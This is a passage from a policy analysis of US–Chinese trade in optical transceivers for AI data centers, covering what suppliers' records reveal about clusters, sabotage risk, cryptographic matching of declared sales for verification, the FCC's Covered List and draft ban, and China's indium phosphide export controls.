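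A module's memory can reach its maker without a network connection if the module is returned under warranty. The memory could hold very little traffic. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so stealing it this way would take a million returned modules holding a megabyte each. But a log of the module's temperature and hours of operation would fit easily, and might reveal how heavily the cluster had been used. A customer could prevent this by erasing or destroying faulty modules.

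Installing malware through a transceiver would require a flaw in the switch software that reads the module's memory. ChinaTalk says nobody has documented such an attack.

Disruption is easier, because a module can corrupt or drop its signal without interpreting the data. The FCC fears that a subtle change to the controller chip could stay inactive until a rare event, such as a sudden rise in temperature. Security researchers showed in a 2013 simulation that someone could hide such a change in a chip, and a later study built one into a working chip. Even a few affected modules could do serious damage, since one unstable link can hold up a whole training run.

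The FCC takes a broader view of the risk than ChinaTalk, warning in a July 2026 fact sheet that compromised components could "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute U.S. communications". ChinaTalk notes that the fact sheet gives no example. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the best-known public allegation of hidden Chinese spy chips, which Bloomberg made in 2018 about Supermicro's server boards. The government might have classified evidence, and ChinaTalk accepts that the lack of a public example does not disprove the risk. On the public evidence, sabotage deserves more attention than data theft.

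A ban on Chinese modules would address both sabotage and what suppliers learn from their orders. Technical safeguards would not address the second, because a supplier has a record of who bought its modules even if they contain nothing malicious.

### What Chinese suppliers cannot see

Chinese makers have at least 73% of world revenue from modules of 800G and above, so up to 27% goes to companies whose order records China cannot demand. A builder that bought all its modules from Coherent or Lumentum would not appear in Chinese records. Few large commercial builders can do this now. Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America's multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026) says the two American companies lack the cleanrooms and automated packaging lines to replace the Chinese leaders soon.

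A single government program could more easily hide its purchases from Chinese suppliers. A classified cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 400,000 to 600,000 modules. Coherent, an American company, had about $1.3 billion in 2025 revenue from modules of 400G and above, or a little over three million modules at $400 each. The cluster would therefore take less than a fifth of Coherent's annual output. Coherent's other customers might then have to buy more from Innolight, but Innolight could not easily tell this from ordinary growth in demand.

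The US government could also run sensitive work on a commercial cluster. Chinese suppliers might know about the cluster's modules, but they could not tell who was using its computers.

Intermediaries hide other buyers from Chinese suppliers. Four of the Wuhan company's five largest customers in 2025 were American, and together they provided 60% of its revenue. One sells networking hardware, one sells compatible transceivers, one supplies memory upgrades, and one provides cloud systems to internet companies and data centers. Most of the modules they buy probably end up with somebody else, so the Wuhan company may not know which cluster uses them. The largest Chinese makers probably know more about the hyperscalers that buy from them directly.

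A module supplier's orders also don't include copper links, such as the cables inside each of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. The supplier would have to learn from other sources how many GPUs work together over the fastest links, which affects how well the cluster can train and run very large models. Nvidia publishes this number for its standard systems, but a company that designs its own accelerators may not.

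Chinese suppliers will see less of Western clusters as co-packaged optics spread. The *Industry Overview* forecasts that these will make up about a third of sales in 2030. Chinese companies could still see some of this equipment by selling the lasers. ChinaTalk explains that these designs put a few powerful lasers in a separate plug-in unit, and the Wuhan company helped found an industry group that sets a standard for such units. A maker of laser units would still know how many each customer had ordered, but would need to know the switch's design to convert that number into bandwidth.

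### What China can learn from public sources

Anyone can estimate American spending on optics from public figures. If optics took 3.1% of capital spending, as LightCounting estimates, then Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent about $5 billion on optics in the second quarter of 2026. An Innolight salesperson would have better figures for individual customers, but the public total is enough to roughly estimate the pace of construction.

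Public sources are also better than order books for finding sites. American developers usually need local permits and a power connection, which tend to leave public records. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment. Companies announce their projects to attract investors and customers. Tom's Hardware counts 35 data centers that Microsoft is building in the United States and another 134 that it plans.

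Supplier records would still help China identify purchases by private companies that publish no accounts, and distinguish a cluster with 1.6T modules from an ordinary data center with slower ones. They might also reveal a delay or a change of plan before the company announced it. This information is useful only for a short time, because most of it becomes public when the cluster opens.

The United States is easier to observe than China for large commercial projects, but the difference is much smaller for state programs.

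| Type of program | China observing the United States | The United States observing China |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial cluster | Accounts, permits, satellite images and Chinese suppliers' records | Satellite images, some tenders and company filings, and foreign sellers' records of parts |
| State work on a commercial cluster | Cluster visible, user hidden | Cluster often visible, user hidden |
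| Separate classified cluster | Hard to find, especially with American modules | Hard to find, especially with Chinese modules |

Neither government can tell from network purchases what a cluster is doing. If an American company announced a huge data center but kept its most capable model secret, its transceiver supplier would know no more about the model than the public does.

### Could both sides compare supplier records?

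In principle, the two governments could agree to have sellers and buyers each declare the same transactions. Nuclear inspectors already have a similar arrangement under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, in which countries report exports of certain nuclear equipment and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm them. For AI, Innolight would declare its sales to an American cloud company, and the cloud company would declare its purchases. Broadcom and its Chinese customers could do the same for DSPs.

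Suppose Innolight declares a million modules and its American customers declare 950,000, and 940,000 serial numbers appear on both lists. The other 60,000 modules on Innolight's list might be in transit or with a reseller. But they would also be enough for an undeclared cluster of 10,000 to 15,000 accelerators, so an inspector would have reason to ask where they are.

Comparing the seller's and buyer's declarations works only if the two are unlikely to conspire. This is reasonable to assume when a Chinese company sells to an American one, because a government that wanted to hide the sale would need help from a company in the other country. When a Chinese module maker sells to a Chinese cloud company, one government could tell both to leave out the same modules. Matched declarations would therefore be most reliable for American clusters, which are already easier to observe. The United States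 would gain little unless the agreement also covered sales inside China and allowed inspections there. China could reasonably demand the same for Coherent's and Lumentum's sales inside the United States.

#### Keeping the records confidential

The lists would contain commercial secrets and could help military planners. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a country less secure. A neutral auditor could collect both lists and report only the differences, but the auditor would hold a detailed record of AI construction in both countries that intelligence services would want to obtain.

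Cryptography could avoid a central copy. Each side might scramble its serial numbers with a public formula and compare the results, but serial numbers follow simple patterns, so an opponent could scramble every possible number and look for matches. A well-known method prevents this with secret keys. The seller converts each serial number x into a large number h(x) and raises it to a secret power a. The buyer does the same with a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's list. All of this uses remainders after division by a large prime number p, which makes the secret powers very hard to recover. The order of the two steps makes no difference:

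(h(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (h(x)ᵇ)ᵃ (mod p)

A serial number on both lists therefore produces the same final value. If the buyer shuffles the seller's list before returning it, the seller learns how many numbers match but not which ones.

The method can't detect modules that both sides leave out. Inspectors could look for these by sampling modules at declared sites. If 5% of the installed modules were missing from the lists, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The Wuhan company says it can trace its products from the wafer to the final packaging, so a maker should be able to explain where an unlisted module came from. Sampling would still miss modules at undeclared sites.

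Both governments would also need to trust the computers that ran the comparison. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that the two sides verify together and use to run computations on secret data. They mainly want to use it to check compliance with rules about AI development, which they think could become possible within five years of serious work. Comparing lists of serial numbers is much simpler, and a few ordinary servers that both sides had inspected might be enough.

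#### What each side would want

China can already demand from its own companies much of the information that American buyers would declare, so it would probably want something more in return for opening its domestic records, such as American makers' order books or easier access to advanced chips. The United States would want the records of sales inside China, which it cannot get by other means. If the United States stopped buying Chinese modules, China would lose its source of information on American buyers and might have more reason to negotiate, but the trade that is easiest to verify would also disappear.

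An American hyperscaler would not want competitors to learn its plans through a leak. Innolight might accept an audit if it helped to keep American customers, who would find an independent check more convincing than Innolight's promise.

Some senior Chinese scientists support verification in general. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, signed a statement in Venice in September 2024 that called for research into ways for states to verify claims about AI safety. He also signed a July 2025 statement in Shanghai that called for verifiable international limits on dangerous AI behaviour. Both statements are about how developers build and test AI, and the signatories do not speak for the Chinese government, so the statements are not evidence that Beijing would disclose its suppliers' accounts.

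### The US-China AI dialogue

The two governments could discuss such ideas in a new forum, which they announced in September 2026 after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communication about incidents. The next exchange will take place by November according to the American text and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and in November according to the Chinese text.

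US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and said that the United States should have "no illusions" about its differences with China.

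Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the agreement more broadly, but the commitment on military decisions is the only specific one Bessent described.

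None of these announced terms requires either country to count chips, declare purchases or admit inspectors. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be very hard to verify, and counting network equipment would not help. The incident channel relies on what each government chooses to report. It might be a convenient way to ask about a suspicious purchase, though neither government has suggested this.

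The leaders' other statements make a stronger agreement look unlikely for now. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for open international cooperation and offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, which is far less than offering to open Chinese companies' accounts. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China shortly before the meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the disputes over chips are unresolved, and the two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

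## Government restrictions and their effect on what each side can observe

By late November 2026 the United States had not banned Chinese optical transceivers, but officials were moving ahead with a draft ban on new models. Under a ban, Chinese suppliers would gradually lose their knowledge of American clusters. A ban might also make Chinese computing easier to estimate, because fewer foreign chips would pass through China to American buyers. Controls on the parts that American companies sell to China would make Chinese computing harder to estimate, because Chinese module makers would turn to domestic parts whose sales records stay in China.

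### The Pentagon's list

In October 2025 Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended adding eight Chinese firms to the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies. The eight included Innolight and Eoptolink, according to *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. The Pentagon added Innolight to the list in June 2026, and Electronics360 reports that the company denied the designation.

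ChinaTalk describes the resulting restrictions as fairly narrow and binding only on the Pentagon. A 2023 defense law stops the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies from June 2026. A year later it also stops the Pentagon from buying their goods through other sellers, with an exception for components. An Innolight module inside another company's switch might fall under that exception. Microsoft and Google can still buy from Innolight for their commercial data centers.

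### How the Covered List works

Most electronic equipment needs authorization from the FCC before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. This authority comes from the FCC's control of radio emissions, and it covers transceivers because fast electronics emit radio waves as a side effect. A 2021 law bars the FCC from authorizing equipment on its Covered List. The FCC cannot add equipment to the list on its own initiative, as Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains. National security officials must first determine that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk.

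The FCC's Covered List originally named companies such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products, beginning with drones. A maker of these products can seek a Conditional Approval, which lets it keep importing while it moves production to the United States. To apply, it must submit a plan for the move and disclose its supply chain. According to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), 71 companies had received approvals by late November, and the average review took 24 days.

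The FCC extended its Covered List restrictions to components on July 22, 2026. Its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) covers "logic-bearing" parts, which process data or run their own software. The FCC will not authorize a device containing such parts from a listed company if that company could not get the same kind of device authorized itself. Optical transceivers can count as logic-bearing parts, while screws do not, according to BTW Media. The rule took effect on October 13, and within weeks the FCC used it to block two products that contained parts from Huawei's HiSilicon, Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports.

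Innolight and Eoptolink are not on the Covered List, so the component rule does not affect their modules. The FCC considered a much broader ban on logic-bearing parts from any company under a foreign adversary's control. It decided against this, citing a lack of support in the comments it received, but reserved the right to reconsider.

Modules already in American data centers would stay there under a ban of this kind, because a listing stops only import and sale. In October 2025 the FCC (2025) adopted a procedure for blocking further imports of models it had previously authorized, but people can still use the ones they own. For drones, routers, inverters and robots, the FCC has so far allowed imports of previously authorized models to continue.

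Operators would still need spares. If 0.5% of modules fail each year, a cluster with a million modules needs 5,000 replacements a year. Five years' worth would cost about $10 million at $400 each, so an operator who feared a complete import ban could afford to stock up.

### The draft ban on new models

Reuters reported on August 4, 2026 that the FCC was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers. Officials wanted it in force by the end of the year but said it might still be changed or dropped. By August 7, Innolight's shares had fallen 10% and Coherent's had risen 17%, according to ChinaTalk.

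The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include hyperscalers and optics companies, objected in an August 13 filing and urged the FCC not to list transceivers or any foreign transceiver company. ChinaTalk found no filing on transceivers from an individual optics company, switch maker or hyperscaler by September 21.

The large buyers made their case in private. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft met with the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Security Council. Reuters later learned that Amazon, Google, Meta, Cisco and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had joined Microsoft in a meeting with White House officials (The Standard, *Trump's China data center curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*). Executives told the officials that American firms could need up to ten years to comply.

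The administration has also suggested a compromise that would ban only Chinese modules capable of 3.2 terabits per second. Volume production of 3.2T modules is about two years away, so American makers would have some time to prepare. Cignal AI (2026) expects Innolight to be a leading maker of these modules, so Innolight would lose a great deal of future business even under this narrower ban.

It is unclear whether a ban would depend on who owns the maker or where the factory is. Cignal AI reads the Reuters report as hinting at a ban on named companies, which would apply wherever they build. It gives the example of a module that Innolight's TeraHop brand makes in Malaysia with a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics. A ban based only on Chinese origin would not cover it.

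Arnold & Porter expects the FCC to follow its recent practice and list all foreign-made transceivers. That would block the Malaysian module, but also new modules that American companies assemble abroad, unless those companies obtained Conditional Approvals.

In mid-November Reuters reported that the measure was moving forward despite the lobbying, though its sources cautioned that the administration could still drop it. Publicity about Nvidia chips smuggled into China had added to the pressure for action. Transceivers were not among the categories Steptoe gave for the Covered List on November 25.

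Better relations between Trump and Xi have not stopped the FCC from restricting other Chinese companies. Hours after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the FCC voted to deny Chinese carriers direct access to American telephone numbers, according to Tiền Phong's *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report. In December 2028, the FCC will also stop recognizing test laboratories in mainland China, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026). Better relations are therefore weak evidence that the transceiver ban will fail.

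### Security and supply

According to FAI, American dependence on Innolight and Eoptolink gives China leverage. The dependence extends beyond AI, because energy and telecommunications companies use the same kinds of module. If China stopped deliveries during a crisis, it could delay American clusters without tampering with the modules.

The FCC is more concerned with tampering. It argues that a malicious change inside a chip can last as long as the device, and that antivirus programs generally cannot detect it. Cignal AI replies that transceivers pose no real security risk. That claim is too strong, since a module could plausibly disrupt traffic even if it could not be used to spy.

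Some officials want to avoid repeating what happened with Huawei, whose equipment American telephone companies had to remove after installing it. Cignal AI rejects the comparison, partly because American networks only ever contained about $150 million of Huawei equipment. But Innolight's American revenue in 2025 alone was about twenty times that amount, so removing Chinese modules later would be far more expensive than removing Huawei's equipment was.

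The supply argument against a quick ban is strong. According to Cignal AI, Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine held 51% of the market for data-center optical components in the first quarter of 2026. Innolight's revenue that quarter was $2.6 billion, compared with $81 million for Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker. Cignal AI thinks assembly and testing would be the hardest work to move out of China, because companies elsewhere already make most of the advanced lasers. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that could take over some of this work, already cannot meet demand.

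Two network equipment vendors told Fierce Network that a U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers could completely derail American data center construction (*Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*). They and the hyperscalers have a commercial interest in keeping their suppliers, so their warnings deserve some caution.

The claimed ten-year transition seems too long for module assembly alone. Innolight plans a large expansion within three years, though it already has the staff, methods and customer approval. Counterpoint Research's warning about Western makers' capacity covers two years at most. Ten years would be more plausible if companies also had to replace Chinese materials and small optical parts.

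A ban on new models would cause less disruption at first, but its effect would depend on what counts as new. Makers keep revising their 800G and 1.6T modules to cut costs, and Cignal AI expects the FCC to treat those revisions as new products. The FCC could soften the effect with waivers. It has granted one-year waivers for hardware changes to consumer routers whose makers could not get the original parts.

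### China's controls on materials

China could respond by withholding materials. In February 2025 it began to require export licences for indium phosphide and two indium compounds that laser makers use to grow crystal layers. An exporter must tell the Commerce Ministry who will use the material and for what. The end user must promise not to change that use or pass the material on without permission. Officials have 45 working days to decide.

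The February controls did not cover indium metal, so its market price is a poor measure of their effect. A four-inch indium phosphide wafer weighs about 24 grams, 79% of which is indium. At an illustrative price of $500 a kilogram, the indium in one wafer costs about $9. Even if the price of indium doubled, the cost of a laser would hardly change.

A delayed export licence for a small shipment of indium phosphide wafers can hold up a large number of optical modules. If one wafer yields 10,000 good continuous-wave (CW) lasers, which is a guess, 400 wafers weighing less than 10 kilograms in total are enough for a million 1.6T modules. AXT, an American company that makes these wafers in Beijing, missed its sales forecast for the last quarter of 2025 because it received fewer export permits than it expected.

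The small quantities also limit China's leverage. A year's supply of wafers for a laser maker would fit in a cupboard, so a company with enough warning could stockpile them if it could find them during the present shortage.

Restrictions on related materials have had larger effects on prices. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and germanium prices outside China rose several-fold over the next two years. Short-range lasers use gallium, and silicon photonics chips often use germanium in their light detectors. China banned exports of both materials to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce but kept the licence requirement.

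American companies told the White House that China might answer a transceiver ban by stopping indium phosphide exports, according to The Standard. Cignal AI says China could also cut off supplies of optical isolators. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, presents the draft ban as dangerous to the United States.

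China responded to other recent American restrictions in August 2026 by tightening export controls on drones and related technology and imposing sanctions on several American companies, Tiền Phong reports. A Chinese ban on indium phosphide exports would be much more serious, because it could provoke the United States to cut off China's supply of DSPs. Yole Group, a market research firm, says the two supply chains depend on each other.

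### China's preference for domestic equipment

The Chinese government has favoured domestic network equipment for more than a decade. Cisco had 60 products on the central government's purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, according to a Reuters analysis. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

Since January 2026, Chinese government buyers have also given Chinese products a 20% price advantage when comparing bids. A Chinese switch offered at 120,000 yuan counts as 96,000 yuan, so it would beat a foreign switch offered at 100,000 yuan. For now, a switch made in China can qualify even if it contains a Broadcom chip. A later requirement for domestic components could change this.

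These policies would reduce China's imports even if the United States did not restrict trade in network parts. American controls can speed up the replacement of imports, but foreign sales records would eventually become much less useful for monitoring without them too.

### What China would stop seeing

A ban on new transceiver models would only slowly reduce what Chinese suppliers know about American clusters. If it covered only 3.2T modules, Innolight would keep receiving orders for 800G and 1.6T modules until customers moved on. If 3.2T modules spread from 2029 as quickly as modules of 800G and above have since 2024, Chinese suppliers might lose most of their information about new American clusters by about 2031.

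The remaining orders would also become harder to interpret. A maker that supplies about half of a customer's modules can estimate the customer's total purchases fairly well. If a ban cut Innolight's share to somewhere between 10% and 30%, a customer that ordered 200,000 modules from it could be buying anywhere from 670,000 to 2 million in total.

The effect would also depend on how the FCC wrote the ban. If the FCC listed Chinese companies by name, they would lose new orders wherever they built the modules. If it listed all foreign-made transceivers, a Chinese company with a factory in the United States might keep its customers, and its managers would still know what those customers were buying.

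China would still have some other sources of information. Customers would keep returning faulty modules of older models under warranty. Chinese laser makers could sell to whoever replaced Innolight, because a CW laser contains no logic and would probably fall outside the component rule.

China's own export licences would provide another source of information. An American laser maker that wants Chinese indium phosphide has to declare the quantity and the intended use. From an application for 400 wafers, an official could estimate that the company would make enough lasers for about a million modules, but would have to guess the yield and the type of laser. The applications would not cover wafers from Japan.

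These restrictions would give the United States more confidentiality. But under a future AI agreement, China could no longer check American declarations against sales by Chinese suppliers.

### How a ban would change the view of China

A ban on Chinese modules would remove one source of error in estimates of Chinese computing. In the earlier illustration, China imports 50 million DSPs a year, exports 42 million of them inside modules and keeps 8 million. If 28 million of the exported modules had gone to American buyers and that trade ended, China would import 22 million DSPs and export 14 million. Eight million would still remain. With an error of 2% in each count, the combined error would fall from 1.3 million modules to about 520,000:

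√(0.44² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.52 million

At four modules per accelerator, the error is 130,000 accelerators instead of 325,000. That is still large enough to hide a cluster of 100,000, and the estimate would still fail if Chinese makers switched to domestic DSPs.

Chinese module exporters would have more reason to switch to Chinese DSPs if they lost their American customers. An exporter now has to satisfy those customers, who have already tested modules with American DSPs. Without them, it could choose a cheaper Chinese chip that suited its remaining buyers. It would also have idle production lines and might welcome an order from a Chinese AI cluster. Factories that had been making 28 million modules a year for American buyers could make the 1.8 million modules for a 100,000-chip Ascend cluster in less than a month.

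American companies would also lose direct contact with the factories. Cloud companies' engineers learn something about a supplier's capacity and parts when they test its products, but they would have little reason to keep testing if their companies could no longer buy the modules.

The FCC's component rule could help a monitor slightly. A Chinese exporter that put a HiSilicon DSP in a module for American customers would risk losing its authorization, so it has good reason to use HiSilicon's chips only in modules for the Chinese market. A monitor could assume that modules exported to the United States contained no HiSilicon DSPs, though they might contain chips from other Chinese designers.

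The FCC has also proposed that makers disclose a hardware bill of materials, a list of the parts in a device and who made them. These lists would show when Chinese DSPs began to appear in modules for American buyers, which might be an early sign that the chips were good enough for Chinese clusters too. The United States would receive fewer lists if it banned the modules.

### Controls on parts sold to China

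A ban on selling DSPs to Chinese module makers would affect monitoring more quickly. It would also hurt American buyers, because in the example above 42 million of the 50 million DSPs are re-exported from China.

The ban would create a protected market for Chinese chip designers. If the chips in each module cost $50, a guess for the slower modules common in China, the chips for 8 million modules a year would be worth $400 million, about two and a half times Centec's total revenue in 2025. A designer with a mediocre DSP could sell it to customers who had no better choice and use the money to improve it.

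The sales records would become unreliable before the ban began. Chinese companies would probably stock up on DSPs, as they did with high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 controls, and these purchases would look like a surge in construction. Imports would then fall to zero while factories used up their stocks, and a monitor could not tell how many clusters had been connected.

The United States could restrict the sales without losing records of them by licensing each one and requiring the module maker to report where its modules went. Officials would then have much better data for a material balance than customs statistics provide. But China might forbid its companies to provide these reports, and companies that wanted privacy would buy domestic chips as soon as they could.

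### Whether lost visibility should decide the matter

A supporter of restrictions could argue that this visibility is worth little. The balance of DSPs cannot reliably reveal a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, and China intends to replace the foreign parts anyway. If Chinese designers could supply all the DSPs China needs by 2030, a ban in 2027 would deprive the United States of about three years of poor data. Preventing the sabotage of one large American cluster might be worth much more.

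This argument is convincing for a ban on Chinese modules, at least as far as monitoring is concerned. The United States would lose little of its own information, and the main harm would be shortages and higher prices. A government expecting to negotiate an agreement soon might still want to preserve trade that both sides could declare.

The argument is weaker for a ban on DSP sales, because the controls would also achieve little. China could use linear-drive modules or DSPs made on an older process instead. A threat to stop DSP sales might help deter China from cutting off indium phosphide supplies, but it would no longer do so once the United States had carried it out and Chinese makers had found substitutes.

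China is much further from replacing foreign accelerators and high-bandwidth memory than foreign transceivers and switches, so export controls on them can limit how much computing it builds. That could easily matter more than having an accurate record of sales. The controls have also driven part of the trade into smuggling, of which neither government has good records.
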